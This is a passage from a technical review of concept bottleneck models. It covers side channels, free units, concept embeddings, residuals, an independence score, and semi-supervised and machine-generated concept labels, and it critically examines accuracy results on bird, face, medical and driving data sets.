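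The teacher has to provide its outputs for all the training data, as well as gradients that show which parts of an input affected its prediction. It also has to be accurate. On two text data sets with teachers trained for the task, a bottleneck with 94 concepts came within 0.2 points of the teacher's accuracy on news topics, and one with 100 concepts matched the teacher on sentences from medical abstracts. The researchers then replaced the medical teacher with a small language model that had no training on the task. The resulting 23-concept bottleneck was 15.9 points more accurate than its teacher but still reached only 43.8%, while a linear classifier on all the active patterns reached 70.9%.

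*AnyBottle* doesn't require a vision-language model. The text experiments used ordinary language models, although the image experiments used a network based on CLIP.

### Learning from a teacher with a fixed list

If the concept list is fixed, a teacher model can still help the label predictor use it better. Tapli and colleagues do this with *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's predicted probabilities. For a photograph labeled "husky", the teacher might give 70% to "husky" and 25% to "Eskimo dog". The label predictor can learn from the 25% that the two breeds look alike, which it couldn't learn from the correct label alone.

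A small network first learns to predict how well an image matches each concept, using scores from a vision-language model as targets. A linear predictor then learns to predict the label from these concept values. Its loss combines the usual task loss, a penalty on its weights, and a term for disagreement with a teacher, which is a linear classifier on the same image features.

| Data set | Bottleneck alone (%) | With distillation (%) | Teacher (%) | Gap before and after (points) |
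|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.3 | 85.5 | 91.3 | 9.0 → 5.8 |
| Places365 | 33.6 | 35.4 | 47.3 | 13.7 → 11.9 |

Distillation closes about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365, a data set of scenes. It can't add information to the concept values, because their training is already finished. The part of the gap it closes therefore came from how the label predictor learned, not from missing concepts. This weakens Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that bottlenecks built on machine-generated concept sets are less accurate than ordinary networks because the sets lack information.

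Distillation needs less from the teacher than *AnyBottle* does, since it uses only the teacher's class scores. But this version depends on a vision-language model to score every training image on every concept, and the choice of that model has a large effect. With the same ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet100, the gap to the teacher was 1.2 points using scores from SigLIP, 2.1 with CLIP, 4.3 with FLAIR and 5.7 with SAIL. Changing the vision-language model could therefore improve accuracy more than distillation did. A hospital with radiologists' labels could train on those instead of relying on a general-purpose model to recognize hardened bone.

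The smaller gaps don't prove that SigLIP detects the named concepts better, because its scores may simply carry more information about the image. Random strings of letters, which had barely affected the purely linear bottleneck, lowered this one's accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, but it still reached around 60%. The researchers call for further study of whether the distilled models rely on such leakage.

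## Does leaving part of the layer unsupervised recover the accuracy?

Free units usually recover most of the accuracy that a full bottleneck loses, and sometimes all of it. With 22 bird attributes, the yes-or-no bottleneck of Marcou and colleagues identified 47.9% of the CUB photographs, and their model with 20 free units identified 68.2%. Hayashi and Sawada's theoretical bound on the learning coefficient also favors partial bottlenecks, though partly because they predict fewer concepts. With free units, however, some predictions no longer follow from the concepts. A developer can estimate how many by switching off the free units and counting the predictions that change.

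### Predicting heart failure from health records

Li and colleagues built their partial bottleneck on Hi-BEHRT, a transformer that reads a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and procedures in overlapping segments and then combines the segments into a summary, m(x). One small network, g, turns this summary into the supervised concepts c. Another, h, turns it into free units that are each either 0 or 1. A classifier, f, uses the concepts and the free units to predict whether the patient will develop heart failure within five years. Training minimizes

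L_Y(f(c, h(m(x))), y) + L_C(g(m(x)), c)

The task loss and the concept loss have equal weight. The classifier learns from the recorded concepts, as in independent training, but the task loss can still change the summary m(x) through the free units. A strict choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers trained the free units with a smooth approximation to that choice, which gradually became sharper.

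With n free yes-or-no units, patients fall into at most 2ⁿ groups. Li and colleagues tried four and six units and used six, which allows 64 groups. They chose yes-or-no units so that a doctor could look at one group of similar patients and ask how changing a concept would affect the predicted risk.

The records covered 1,975,630 patients, just under 5% of whom developed heart failure. The first task used all of these patients, and its concepts were atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), high blood pressure and diabetes. The second task used only patients with coronary heart disease, and its concepts were years since that diagnosis and visits per year to a hospital or general practitioner.

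### Is the accuracy comparable?

Li and colleagues compared the partial bottleneck with an ordinary Hi-BEHRT on AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a patient who develops heart failure gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. AUPRC summarizes, across all thresholds, the fraction of patients flagged as high-risk who develop heart failure. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and, in the first task, an AUPRC of about 0.05. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over random seeds.

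| Task | Measure | Hi-BEHRT | Partial bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | AUROC | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| All patients | AUPRC | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Coronary heart disease | AUROC | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.01 |
| Coronary heart disease | AUPRC | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |

"Comparable" fairly describes the first task, where the AUROC difference is about as large as the uncertainty, but it is too generous for the second, where both measures fall by 0.03, well outside the intervals. The share of patient pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order on the second task rises from 10% to 13%.

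The cause of this loss is unclear because, unlike Hi-BEHRT, the partial bottleneck both learns concepts and compresses everything else about a patient into six yes-or-no values. Li and colleagues did not train a version with the same narrow layer and no concept labels. They also did not train a full bottleneck, so the results don't show how much accuracy the free units recovered.

The concepts in the first task were unusually easy to predict. For example, a patient counted as having diabetes if the diagnosis appeared in the record before the prediction date, and the network read that same record. A radiologist's findings are harder to predict because the network has to detect them in the image.

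### What the free units encode

In the first task, the model used only 22 of the 64 possible groups. In one group, adding high blood pressure to atrial fibrillation and diabetes raised the predicted risk of heart failure by 20%. Li and colleagues considered such a change plausible only if enough patients in the group already had the new combination of conditions. Only six groups met this requirement for adding atrial fibrillation to diabetes and high blood pressure.

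The free units also carry some of the same information as the concepts. In the atrial fibrillation analysis, patients with only diabetes and patients with only high blood pressure had no group in common, so the free units must distinguish the two conditions. If a doctor changes the concepts from diabetes to high blood pressure, the free units keep the values typical of a diabetic patient, and the new prediction is based on a combination that may never have appeared in training.

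Li and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts and free units are not independent and that the grouping is hard to explain. They suggest describing each group by its patients' characteristics. A doctor could then learn, for example, that a group is mostly elderly, but not which features of a patient's record put them in it.

### Adding free units to the bird model

Sawada and Nakamura measured the benefit of free units more directly. Their model for CUB has the usual 112 supervised attributes and 144 free units, which have no labels. Extra loss terms train the free units to retain information about the image and keep the explanation stable under small changes. For each image, the model also sets the less active half of the free units to zero so that fewer contribute to the prediction.

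| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, 112 supervised units | 0.199 ± 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Unsupervised units only, 256 | 0.191 ± 0.003 | 0.053 |
| Both, 112 supervised and 144 free | 0.177 ± 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Both, 112 supervised and 16 free | 0.183 ± 0.003 | 0.028 |

The combined model's error rate is 2.2 points lower than the bottleneck's, and it predicts the concepts slightly better. Sixteen free units are enough for 1.6 points of that improvement, and the difference between 16 and 144 units is within the variation between runs. A developer who wants to limit the side channel could therefore start with a small one.

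Sawada and Nakamura did not include a prediction-only network, but Koh and colleagues trained one on the same data with the same Inception-v3 backbone, and its error was 17.5%. Compared with that network, the free units reduce the accuracy gap from 2.4 points to 0.2, though this is approximate because the results come from two papers. Koh and colleagues' multitask model was still more accurate, with an error of 16.2%.

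The gain is not due to the free units alone. In an ordinary bottleneck with a linear label predictor, a concept such as "black wings" has the same weight for every photograph. Sawada and Nakamura calculate a class score as

θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + …

where a separate three-layer network computes the weights θ from the image. If a concept has the value 1 for every bird, its weight alone could carry the whole species score. The weights are therefore a second side channel, which would remain even if a developer removed every free unit. The paper treats its model without free units as equivalent to an ordinary bottleneck, so it doesn't measure how much the changing weights contribute.

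In another experiment, Sawada and Nakamura replaced randomly chosen supervised attributes with free units, keeping the total at 112. As they replaced more attributes, the ordinary bottleneck became much less accurate, while the combined model's accuracy changed only slightly. The predicted units also matched the full list of attributes less and less closely, so the free units had not simply relearned the missing attributes.

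### Driving scenes

Sawada and Nakamura also tested the model on BDD-OIA, which contains 22,924 driving videos. The model uses the last frame of each video to decide which of four actions are possible: driving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The 21 concepts are reasons such as "traffic light is green". The combined model had nine free units. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average over actions | Concepts, overall |
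|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.412 |
| Unsupervised units only | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 | 0.216 |
| Both | 0.803 | 0.751 | 0.525 | 0.551 | 0.658 | 0.522 |

Most of the improvement comes from turns. The F1 score rises by 0.094 for right turns and 0.068 for left turns, but by less than 0.02 for driving forward and stopping. One plausible reason is that the 21 concepts cover the conditions for a turn less completely than those for the other actions. Unsupervised units alone do worse than the bottleneck here, unlike on the bird data, so the concept labels provide information that the network did not learn from the action labels.

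The best multitask model in the comparison averaged 0.718 on the actions, well above the combined model's 0.658, but only 0.422 on the concepts. It also used detailed features of individual objects, which the combined model did not. A multitask model limited to features of the whole scene scored 0.392 on the actions. In this comparison, then, the choice of image features matters more than whether the prediction passes through the concepts.

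### Two vectors for each concept

A concept embedding model has no separate free units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead gave each concept more room by representing it with a vector. For "black wings", the model works as follows:

1. It computes two vectors from the image, one for "black wings present" and one for "black wings absent".
2. A small scoring layer reads both vectors and predicts the probability p that the wings are black.
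3. The model mixes the vectors, multiplying the first by p and the second by 1 − p, and adds the results.
4. It joins the mixed vectors of all concepts into one long list, from which a linear layer predicts the species.

Suppose the "present" vector is (0.8, 0.2), the "absent" vector is (0.1, 0.9), and p is 0.9. The mixture is 0.9 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.1 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.73, 0.27). A user who knows that the wings are not black can set p to 0, which changes the mixture to (0.1, 0.9).

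To prepare the label predictor for such corrections, the researchers replaced p with the true value for a random quarter of the concepts during training. For those concepts, the task loss updates only the vector that matches the true value.

Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry information beyond the concept. Two birds with black wings can have different "present" vectors, and the linear layer can use the difference to tell a crow from a raven. These differences remain after a correction, unlike in a bottleneck with one number per concept, because the correction only selects one of two vectors that the network has already computed.

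In the CUB experiment, each concept's vector has 16 numbers, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers from the 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared this design with a hybrid model that has 112 supervised units and 1,680 free ones. Their prediction-only baseline is the same hybrid without the concept loss. The CelebA task is the one with 256 classes and six of the eight relevant attributes.

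| Model | CUB accuracy (%) | CUB gap (points) | CelebA accuracy (%) | CelebA gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 73.4 | 0 | 26.8 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | 67.1 | 6.3 | 24.2 | 2.6 |
| Probability bottleneck | 73.0 | 0.4 | 25.1 | 1.7 |
| Hybrid with free units | 70.7 | 2.7 | 30.2 | −3.4 |
| Concept embeddings | 77.1 | −3.7 | 30.6 | −3.8 |

The concept embedding model is more accurate than the baseline on both data sets, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The hybrid gains nearly as much on CelebA, so the concept labels themselves probably improved the features there, as they did for the multitask model of Koh and colleagues. On CUB, the hybrid's result is too uncertain to rank. Its 95% interval runs from 64.3% to 77.7%, and a hybrid trained with only 28 attributes reached 77.2%.

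The two designs differ most when a user corrects concepts. Corrections substantially raised the concept embedding model's accuracy and wrong corrections lowered it, but neither had much effect on the hybrid's accuracy. The hybrid had evidently learned to predict the species mostly from its free units, which outnumber the concepts fifteen to one.

### Adding a residual to a finished bottleneck

A developer can also add a side channel after training. In Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the starting point is a network that someone has already trained for the task or for general use. The researchers first find a direction in the network's features for each concept, using labeled examples or the text encoder of a vision-language model. They then train a linear label predictor on how strongly each image's features point in those directions. Finally, they freeze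 this bottleneck and train a second linear predictor, the *residual*, directly on the features. The class scores are the sum of the two:

concept score + residual score

The table compares the original network with the bottleneck before and after adding the residual. When accuracy rises from 52% to 68%, the residual must have changed the prediction for at least 16% of images. The last column gives this minimum.

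| Data set | Original (%) | Bottleneck (%) | With residual (%) | Gap before and after (points) | Changed predictions, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 11.1 → 1.7 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 18.1 → 2.1 | 16.0 |
| CUB | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 2.4 → 0.2 | 2.2 |

The residual closes most of the accuracy gap in every case, but we should expect this for any set of concepts. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the original classifier is linear in the features e, with scores We. The concept scores are also linear in e, so they can be written as Ve. Adding a residual of (W − V)e gives Ve + (W − V)e = We, the original classifier's scores. This works even if the concepts are useless, so the recovered accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are good.

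Better concepts reduced the gap without a side channel. For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced 170 labeled concepts with 527 text descriptions from a public database of everyday knowledge. This raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%, closing 8 points of the 18-point gap. They warn that the vision-language model behind these descriptions is less reliable for specialized concepts, such as the bluish-white veil that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

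Unlike training everything together, this design keeps the bottleneck frozen, so the concept weights do not depend on the residual and the model still works if a user removes the residual. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that the residual mostly changed wrong predictions and left confident ones unchanged. They expect the residual to dominate when the concepts are insufficient for the task.

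### Free units that respond to corrections

Marcou and colleagues make their free units respond to corrections by predicting a joint normal distribution over the scores of all supervised and free units. The distribution includes their covariances, which describe how the scores vary together for a given image. When a user corrects a concept, the expected score of a free unit changes by

(covariance of the two scores ÷ variance of the concept score) × change in the concept score

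If a free unit's score has a covariance of 0.5 with the concept score, the concept score has a variance of 1, and the correction raises the concept score by 2, the free unit's expected score rises by 1. If the covariance is zero, its expected score does not change.

They tested the design on CUB with 22 attributes and on AwA2 with 9. The "intervention loss" in the table is an extra training term they added, meant to make the model respond to corrections.

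| Model | CUB, 22 attributes (%) | AwA2, 9 attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| 20 free units | 64.4 | 91.9 |
| 20 free units and intervention loss | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |

On AwA2, the gap falls from 24.3 points to less than 1. The models with free units are also over 15 points more accurate than a classifier that receives the true values of the nine attributes, so they must be using information that those attributes don't contain.

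On the bird data, by contrast, the bottleneck loses accuracy mostly because it mispredicts attributes, not because attributes are missing. The 22 true attributes are enough to identify 84.9% of the birds, but the bottleneck reaches only 47.9%. Free units help by giving the label predictor other evidence when a predicted attribute is wrong. Better attribute predictions could in principle recover much of the same accuracy without free units.

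The apparent 3.4-point advantage of the model with free units over the prediction-only network on CUB is also doubtful. The prediction-only network does not use concept labels, so removing attributes should not affect it. Yet its accuracy is 68.6% in the experiment with all 112 attributes and 64.8% in the one with 22. The model with free units is 0.4 points below the higher figure. The free units still recover nearly all of the lost accuracy, but they may not raise it above that of the prediction-only network.

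### Measuring reliance on the side channel

To measure how much a partial bottleneck relies on its side channel, Debot and Marra run the same model in two modes. In default mode, the label predictor receives the concepts and the side channel's values for each image. In bottleneck mode, it still receives each image's concepts, but the side channel's values are the same for every image, such as their average over the training data, so only the concepts can make predictions differ between images.

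The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label with and without the side channel. If disabling the side channel changes 400 of 1,000 predictions, the score is 60%. A full bottleneck scores 100%. One sentence in the paper describes the score as the frequency of changed predictions, but the formula counts the unchanged ones, so a higher score means less reliance on the side channel.

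The score limits how much accuracy a side channel can add. If the model classifies an image correctly only in default mode, its predictions in the two modes must differ, so with a score of 95%, the side channel adds at most 5 points of accuracy. The CIFAR-100 model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues gains 16 points from its residual, so its score with the residual dropped is at most 84%.

A test set gives only an estimate of the true score. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. For n independent test examples, the probability that the estimate is wrong by at least ε is at most

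2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 examples, ε is 0.043, so a measured score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper gives 58% to 62% for this case, which is too narrow. Guaranteeing an error of at most 2 points would take about 4,600 examples.

The score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because it can be high even when a model ignores its concepts. Suppose 90% of patients are healthy, and a model diagnoses everyone correctly from the side channel alone. In bottleneck mode it has no information about individual patients, so it might predict "healthy" for all of them. The two modes would then agree for 90% of patients, giving a score of 90%. A developer can detect this by also reporting the accuracy in bottleneck mode and comparing it with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

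### Training against reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra turned the test into a training penalty. For each training example, the label predictor runs in both modes, and the loss increases with the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities. The full training loss is

task loss + α × concept loss + β × difference between the modes

If default mode gives a 90% probability that a face is young and bottleneck mode gives 60%, one measure of the difference is 0.3. Probabilities work better here than the score, because small changes to the network usually leave the predicted labels, and so the score, unchanged. The model can reduce the penalty by using the side channel less or by learning to predict better from the concepts. During this training, the model also learns the constant that replaces the side channel's values.

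They tested several designs on CelebA, where the model predicts whether a face is male, young and attractive from the other attributes in the data set. To keep extra information out of the concept values, they passed only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor and blocked the task gradient from changing those concepts. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, meaning they relied heavily on the side channel. The penalty raised scores considerably, and strengthening it let developers give up more accuracy for greater independence from the side channel.

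For a model with a linear label predictor, the most accurate version trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel units, but adding it gave the largest weights to concepts such as gray hair and made the side channel's total weight much smaller.

Debot and Marra chose the most accurate model from many penalty strengths and network sizes, so the loss of 0.19 points is close to the smallest possible with the penalty. Reaching a score near 100% could lower accuracy more. CelebA's other attributes do not fully determine the three labels, so at some point a stronger penalty must remove information needed to predict them.

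The second data set, MNIST-Addition, shows the effect of the label predictor. Each input is two handwritten digits, and the task is to predict their sum. The concepts identify both digits, so they contain all the information the task requires. Even so, models trained only for accuracy used the side channel heavily. With the penalty, models whose label predictor was a neural network became almost independent of the side channel and stayed accurate.

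Models with a linear label predictor could be accurate or independent, but not both. A linear layer can't even tell a sum of 1 from a sum of 0 or 2, because that is the XOR problem. The side channel makes this possible by supplying combinations of digits as extra inputs. Using a simple, readable label predictor therefore made the model depend more on units that nobody can interpret. Debot and Marra avoided this in a model that predicts with logical rules by giving it rules from a decision tree trained on the true digits. That model was nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence.

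Other methods encourage a model to use its concepts without directly discouraging use of the side channel. One randomly switches off the side channel during training, and another trains the concepts to predict the label on their own before the side channel contributes. In the CelebA comparison, both improved the score less than the penalty did.

### Responding to corrections is a different property

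The penalty also made models respond more strongly to corrected concepts, but a strong response doesn't imply a high score. With all 22 attributes corrected, Marcou and colleagues' bird model identified over 90% of the birds, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier on the same true attributes. The model clearly uses its concepts, but the additional accuracy probably comes from its free units. Such a model may suit users who want to correct mistakes, but it doesn't suit those who need the concepts to account for the whole prediction.

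Researchers disagree about which of these users to design for. Tapli and colleagues reject side channels because they make part of the prediction depend on units with no human meaning. Their alternative, distillation, keeps the bottleneck intact but closes only part of the accuracy gap. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept sets are usually incomplete, and that when they are, even a model whose concepts carry no extra information cannot fully explain its predictions. He would therefore accept side channels and other forms of leakage as long as the model remains accurate and responds correctly to interventions.

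This reply is more convincing as a point about explaining the label than about explaining the model's answer. If the concepts omit the difference between crows and ravens, no explanation based on them can explain why a bird is a raven. But a full bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts can still show exactly how the model reached its answer, even when that answer is wrong, whereas a partial bottleneck can reach the right answer using information that the concepts don't capture.

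A hospital can make this choice separately for each x-ray by comparing the grades from default and bottleneck mode. When the grades match, the radiologist can check the prediction against the listed findings. When they differ, the software can show both and warn that the findings alone do not support the default-mode grade.

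## How many concept labels are needed?

A network can often stay about as accurate at its task when only a tenth of the training images have concept labels, and sometimes when people label none. Its concept predictions get worse sooner than its task accuracy as the number of labels falls. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, task accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of full supervision with labels on 5% to 50% of the images, while the concepts became more precise with every increase in labels. On CUB, the smallest share was 200 photographs.

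In joint training, an image without concept labels contributes only to the task loss, so removing labels loosens the constraint on the network. This helps explain why task accuracy stays steady. To find out whether there are enough labels, a developer also has to measure concept accuracy.

Having concept labels for only some images is a different problem from a missing concept, which has no labels on any image. It also differs from having machine-generated labels, which may cover every image and still be wrong.

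### Spreading labels to similar images

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimated the missing labels from similar images. Their model represents each concept by a vector, as concept embedding models do, and every training image has a task label. It handles an image without concept labels in four steps:

1. An image encoder finds the labeled images with the most similar features.
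2. The model averages their concept labels, giving closer images more weight.
3. It compares each concept's vector with every region of the image and marks the concept as present if the average similarity passes a threshold.
4. An alignment loss penalizes disagreement between the two estimates.

The weights in the second step are proportional to one divided by the distance. Suppose the two nearest photographs are at distances 0.1 and 0.3, and only the nearer one shows a bird with black wings. Their weights are then 75% and 25%, so the estimate for "black wings" is 0.75.

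The table gives task accuracy and concept accuracy in percent. The last two rows show ordinary models trained with concept labels on every image.

| Images with concept labels | CUB task | CUB concepts | AwA2 task | AwA2 concepts | Skin lesions task | Skin lesions concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 66.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 85.1 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 5% | 67.4 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
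| 10% | 67.7 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 96.5 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| 20% | 70.1 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 96.8 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| All, concept embeddings | 79.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 95.9 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| All, ordinary bottleneck | 67.3 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 96.5 | 75.4 | 74.3 |

With 10% of the concept labels, Hu and colleagues report an average loss of 3.93 points of task accuracy across four data sets. The loss is about 12 points on CUB, where the fully labeled concept embedding model is much better. The average also includes a gain on AwA2 and the results on a set of blood cell images, where nearly every model exceeds 99%. None of these comparisons includes a prediction-only network, so they don't measure the accuracy gap between such a network and a concept-based one.

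The concept accuracies on CUB are also less impressive than they look, because only about 20% of the attribute labels are positive. A model that always answered "absent" would be right about 80% of the time. The model trained with 10% of the labels gets 9.1% of the attributes wrong, two and a half times the error of the concept embedding model trained with all of them.

Task accuracy depends only loosely on the concept labels, as a comparison with simpler models shows. Hu and colleagues gave an ordinary bottleneck and a concept embedding model the same nearest-neighbor labels for CUB, again starting from 10%. Both predicted about 84% to 85% of the attributes correctly, which is barely better than giving every image the same answers. But the ordinary bottleneck identified only 9.8% of the birds, while the embedding model identified 63.1%, so the embedding model's vectors must have carried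 other information about the birds. A developer who saw only the 63.1% would not notice how poor the concept predictions were.

The nearest-neighbor estimates helped most when labels were scarcest. Without them, CUB task accuracy fell from 66.7% to 59.9% with one labeled photograph per species, but only from 67.7% to 67.3% with 10% of the labels. CUB is an easy case for spreading labels because, in the usual class-level version, one labeled photograph of a species determines the labels of all other photographs of that species.

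### Small medical data sets

That shortcut doesn't work for medical images, because two patients with the same diagnosis can have different findings. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to medical images. The 2024 version finds similar images using features learned from everyday photographs. The new version uses the diagnostic network's own features and updates them after each pass through the training data. It also shares information between related concepts through a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items.

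They tested it on 671 ultrasound scans of the placenta with 45 concepts, 254 breast ultrasound images with 7 concepts, and 3,205 skin images with 22 concepts. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they included a prediction-only ResNet. The table gives task accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Training images with concept labels | Placenta | Breast | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.3 ± 9.9 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | 72.3 ± 1.1 |
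| 10% | 76.9 ± 3.9 | 65.5 ± 7.1 | 74.0 ± 1.0 |
| 40% | 78.8 ± 4.2 | 75.3 ± 4.2 | 75.9 ± 0.8 |
| 80% | 81.9 ± 3.5 | 64.7 ± 9.9 | 75.9 ± 0.9 |
| 100% | 79.9 ± 2.4 | 74.1 ± 7.8 | 77.5 ± 1.2 |
| Prediction-only ResNet | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 74.1 ± 3.4 | 77.9 ± 0.9 |

With 10% of the labels, the model trails the ResNet by 1.3 points on placenta scans, 8.6 on breast images and 3.9 on skin images. With 40%, it matches the ResNet on the two ultrasound sets (placenta and breast) and trails it by 2 points on skin images.

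The breast results are too noisy to show how many labels are enough. The test set has about 51 images, so a single image changes accuracy by 2 points, and the model did worse with 80% of the labels than with 40%. The skin results are steadier, but the model predicts the skin concepts poorly. Concept accuracy is 88% with a tenth of the labels and 90% with all of them, but AUROC is 55% and 62%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. Most of the skin concepts are rare, so a model can get high accuracy by rarely detecting any. More labeled images might not fix this, since AUROC was low even with all the labels.

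### Letting a machine choose and label the concepts

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed human concept labels altogether. They started from a trained image network and added concepts as follows:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the features that help to recognize each class, the things usually seen near it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
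2. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name, and concepts that appear in none of the training images.
3. CLIP scores how well each training image matches each remaining concept. A new linear layer learns to produce outputs that rise and fall with those scores, and the method drops any concept that the layer can't reproduce well.
4. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concepts, using only 25 to 35 of them per class on average.

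The final layer's sparsity could reduce accuracy on its own, so they also trained an equally sparse layer directly on the original network's features.

| Data set | Concepts | Original network (%) | Original features, sparse layer (%) | Label-free bottleneck (%) | Gap to original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 5.0 |
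| CUB | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 2.4 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 4.2 |

The bottleneck is 2 to 5 points less accurate than the original network. On three of the five data sets, it is more accurate than the sparse layer on the original features, so limiting each class to a few inputs probably causes much of the loss there. On CUB and ImageNet, using concepts lowers accuracy by about 2 points beyond the effect of sparsity.

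These small gaps are weak evidence that the concepts are right. On ImageNet and Places365, the bottleneck has more concepts than the 2,048 features of the network it is built on, so it doesn't have to discard any information. Oikarinen and colleagues checked how closely each unit followed CLIP's scores, but those scores could be wrong about what an image contains.

Machine labels also don't have to cover every image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) generates labels for some image–concept pairs and trains the concept layer only on those.

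### How machine labels compare with expert labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared machine and expert labels on the same fixed lists of concepts. They used CUB, celebrity faces from CelebA, and Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with colored objects.

The quality of machine labels depended heavily on the images. On the birds, 97% of the attributes that the object detector Grounding DINO reported were correct according to the expert labels, and it found 90% of the attributes present. On the faces, both figures were around 55%. On the simple shapes, only 18% of the attributes it reported were correct. The models must have encountered words like "red" and "cube", so the researchers suspect that synthetic scenes differ too much from the photographs the models learned from.

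They then trained bottlenecks on each source of labels. The table gives the F1 score for the task and a score for how well the model ranks images by each concept, both with a maximum of 1.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes task | Shapes concepts | Faces task | Faces concepts | Birds task | Birds concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free bottleneck) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
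| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA, asked yes-or-no questions | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The label-free bottleneck nearly matches or beats the expert-labeled one on every task, but its concepts are far worse. A developer who compared only task scores would conclude that expert labels were unnecessary.

The concept scores are more reliable as a ranking than as absolute values. The paper describes them as AUROC values, but a score of 0.17 would then be much worse than guessing. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.72 for the label-free bottleneck on the shapes, compared with 0.31 in the first paper. In both papers, expert labels still produce much better concepts.

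According to the abstract of the comparison, concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated", but the paper's analysis of 75 trained models measures quality in three ways. *Disentanglement* is high if each learned concept carries information about its own true concept and no other. Its rank correlation with the concept score is 0.86, where 1 would mean both measures put the models in the same order. *Impurity* measures relationships between learned concepts that are absent from the true ones, and its correlation with the concept score is −0.76. More accurate concepts were therefore clearly better on both measures.

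Leakage is the exception. Debole and colleagues estimated it by training one classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the task. If the predicted concepts give better results, they must contain extra information. By this measure, on the birds the expert-labeled model leaked more than any other, and on the faces it leaked about as much as the least leaky model. Good labels teach a network to recognize a concept but don't stop it from encoding other things in the same unit. The measure makes models that do badly at the task look less leaky, since their predicted concepts can't give better results than the true ones.

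### Combining machine features with a few expert labels

*Concepts Worth Having* offers a compromise. An expert labels 340 images, and a Gaussian process predicts labels for other images from the labeled ones nearest to them in the feature space of CLIP or another pretrained image model. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts the expert should label next.

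The table compares F1 scores for the concepts. The 340 images are between 0.7% and 7% of each training set.

| Data set | No expert labels, label-free bottleneck | 340 images, ordinary bottleneck | 340 images, Gaussian process with CLIP | All images, ordinary bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
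| Birds | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

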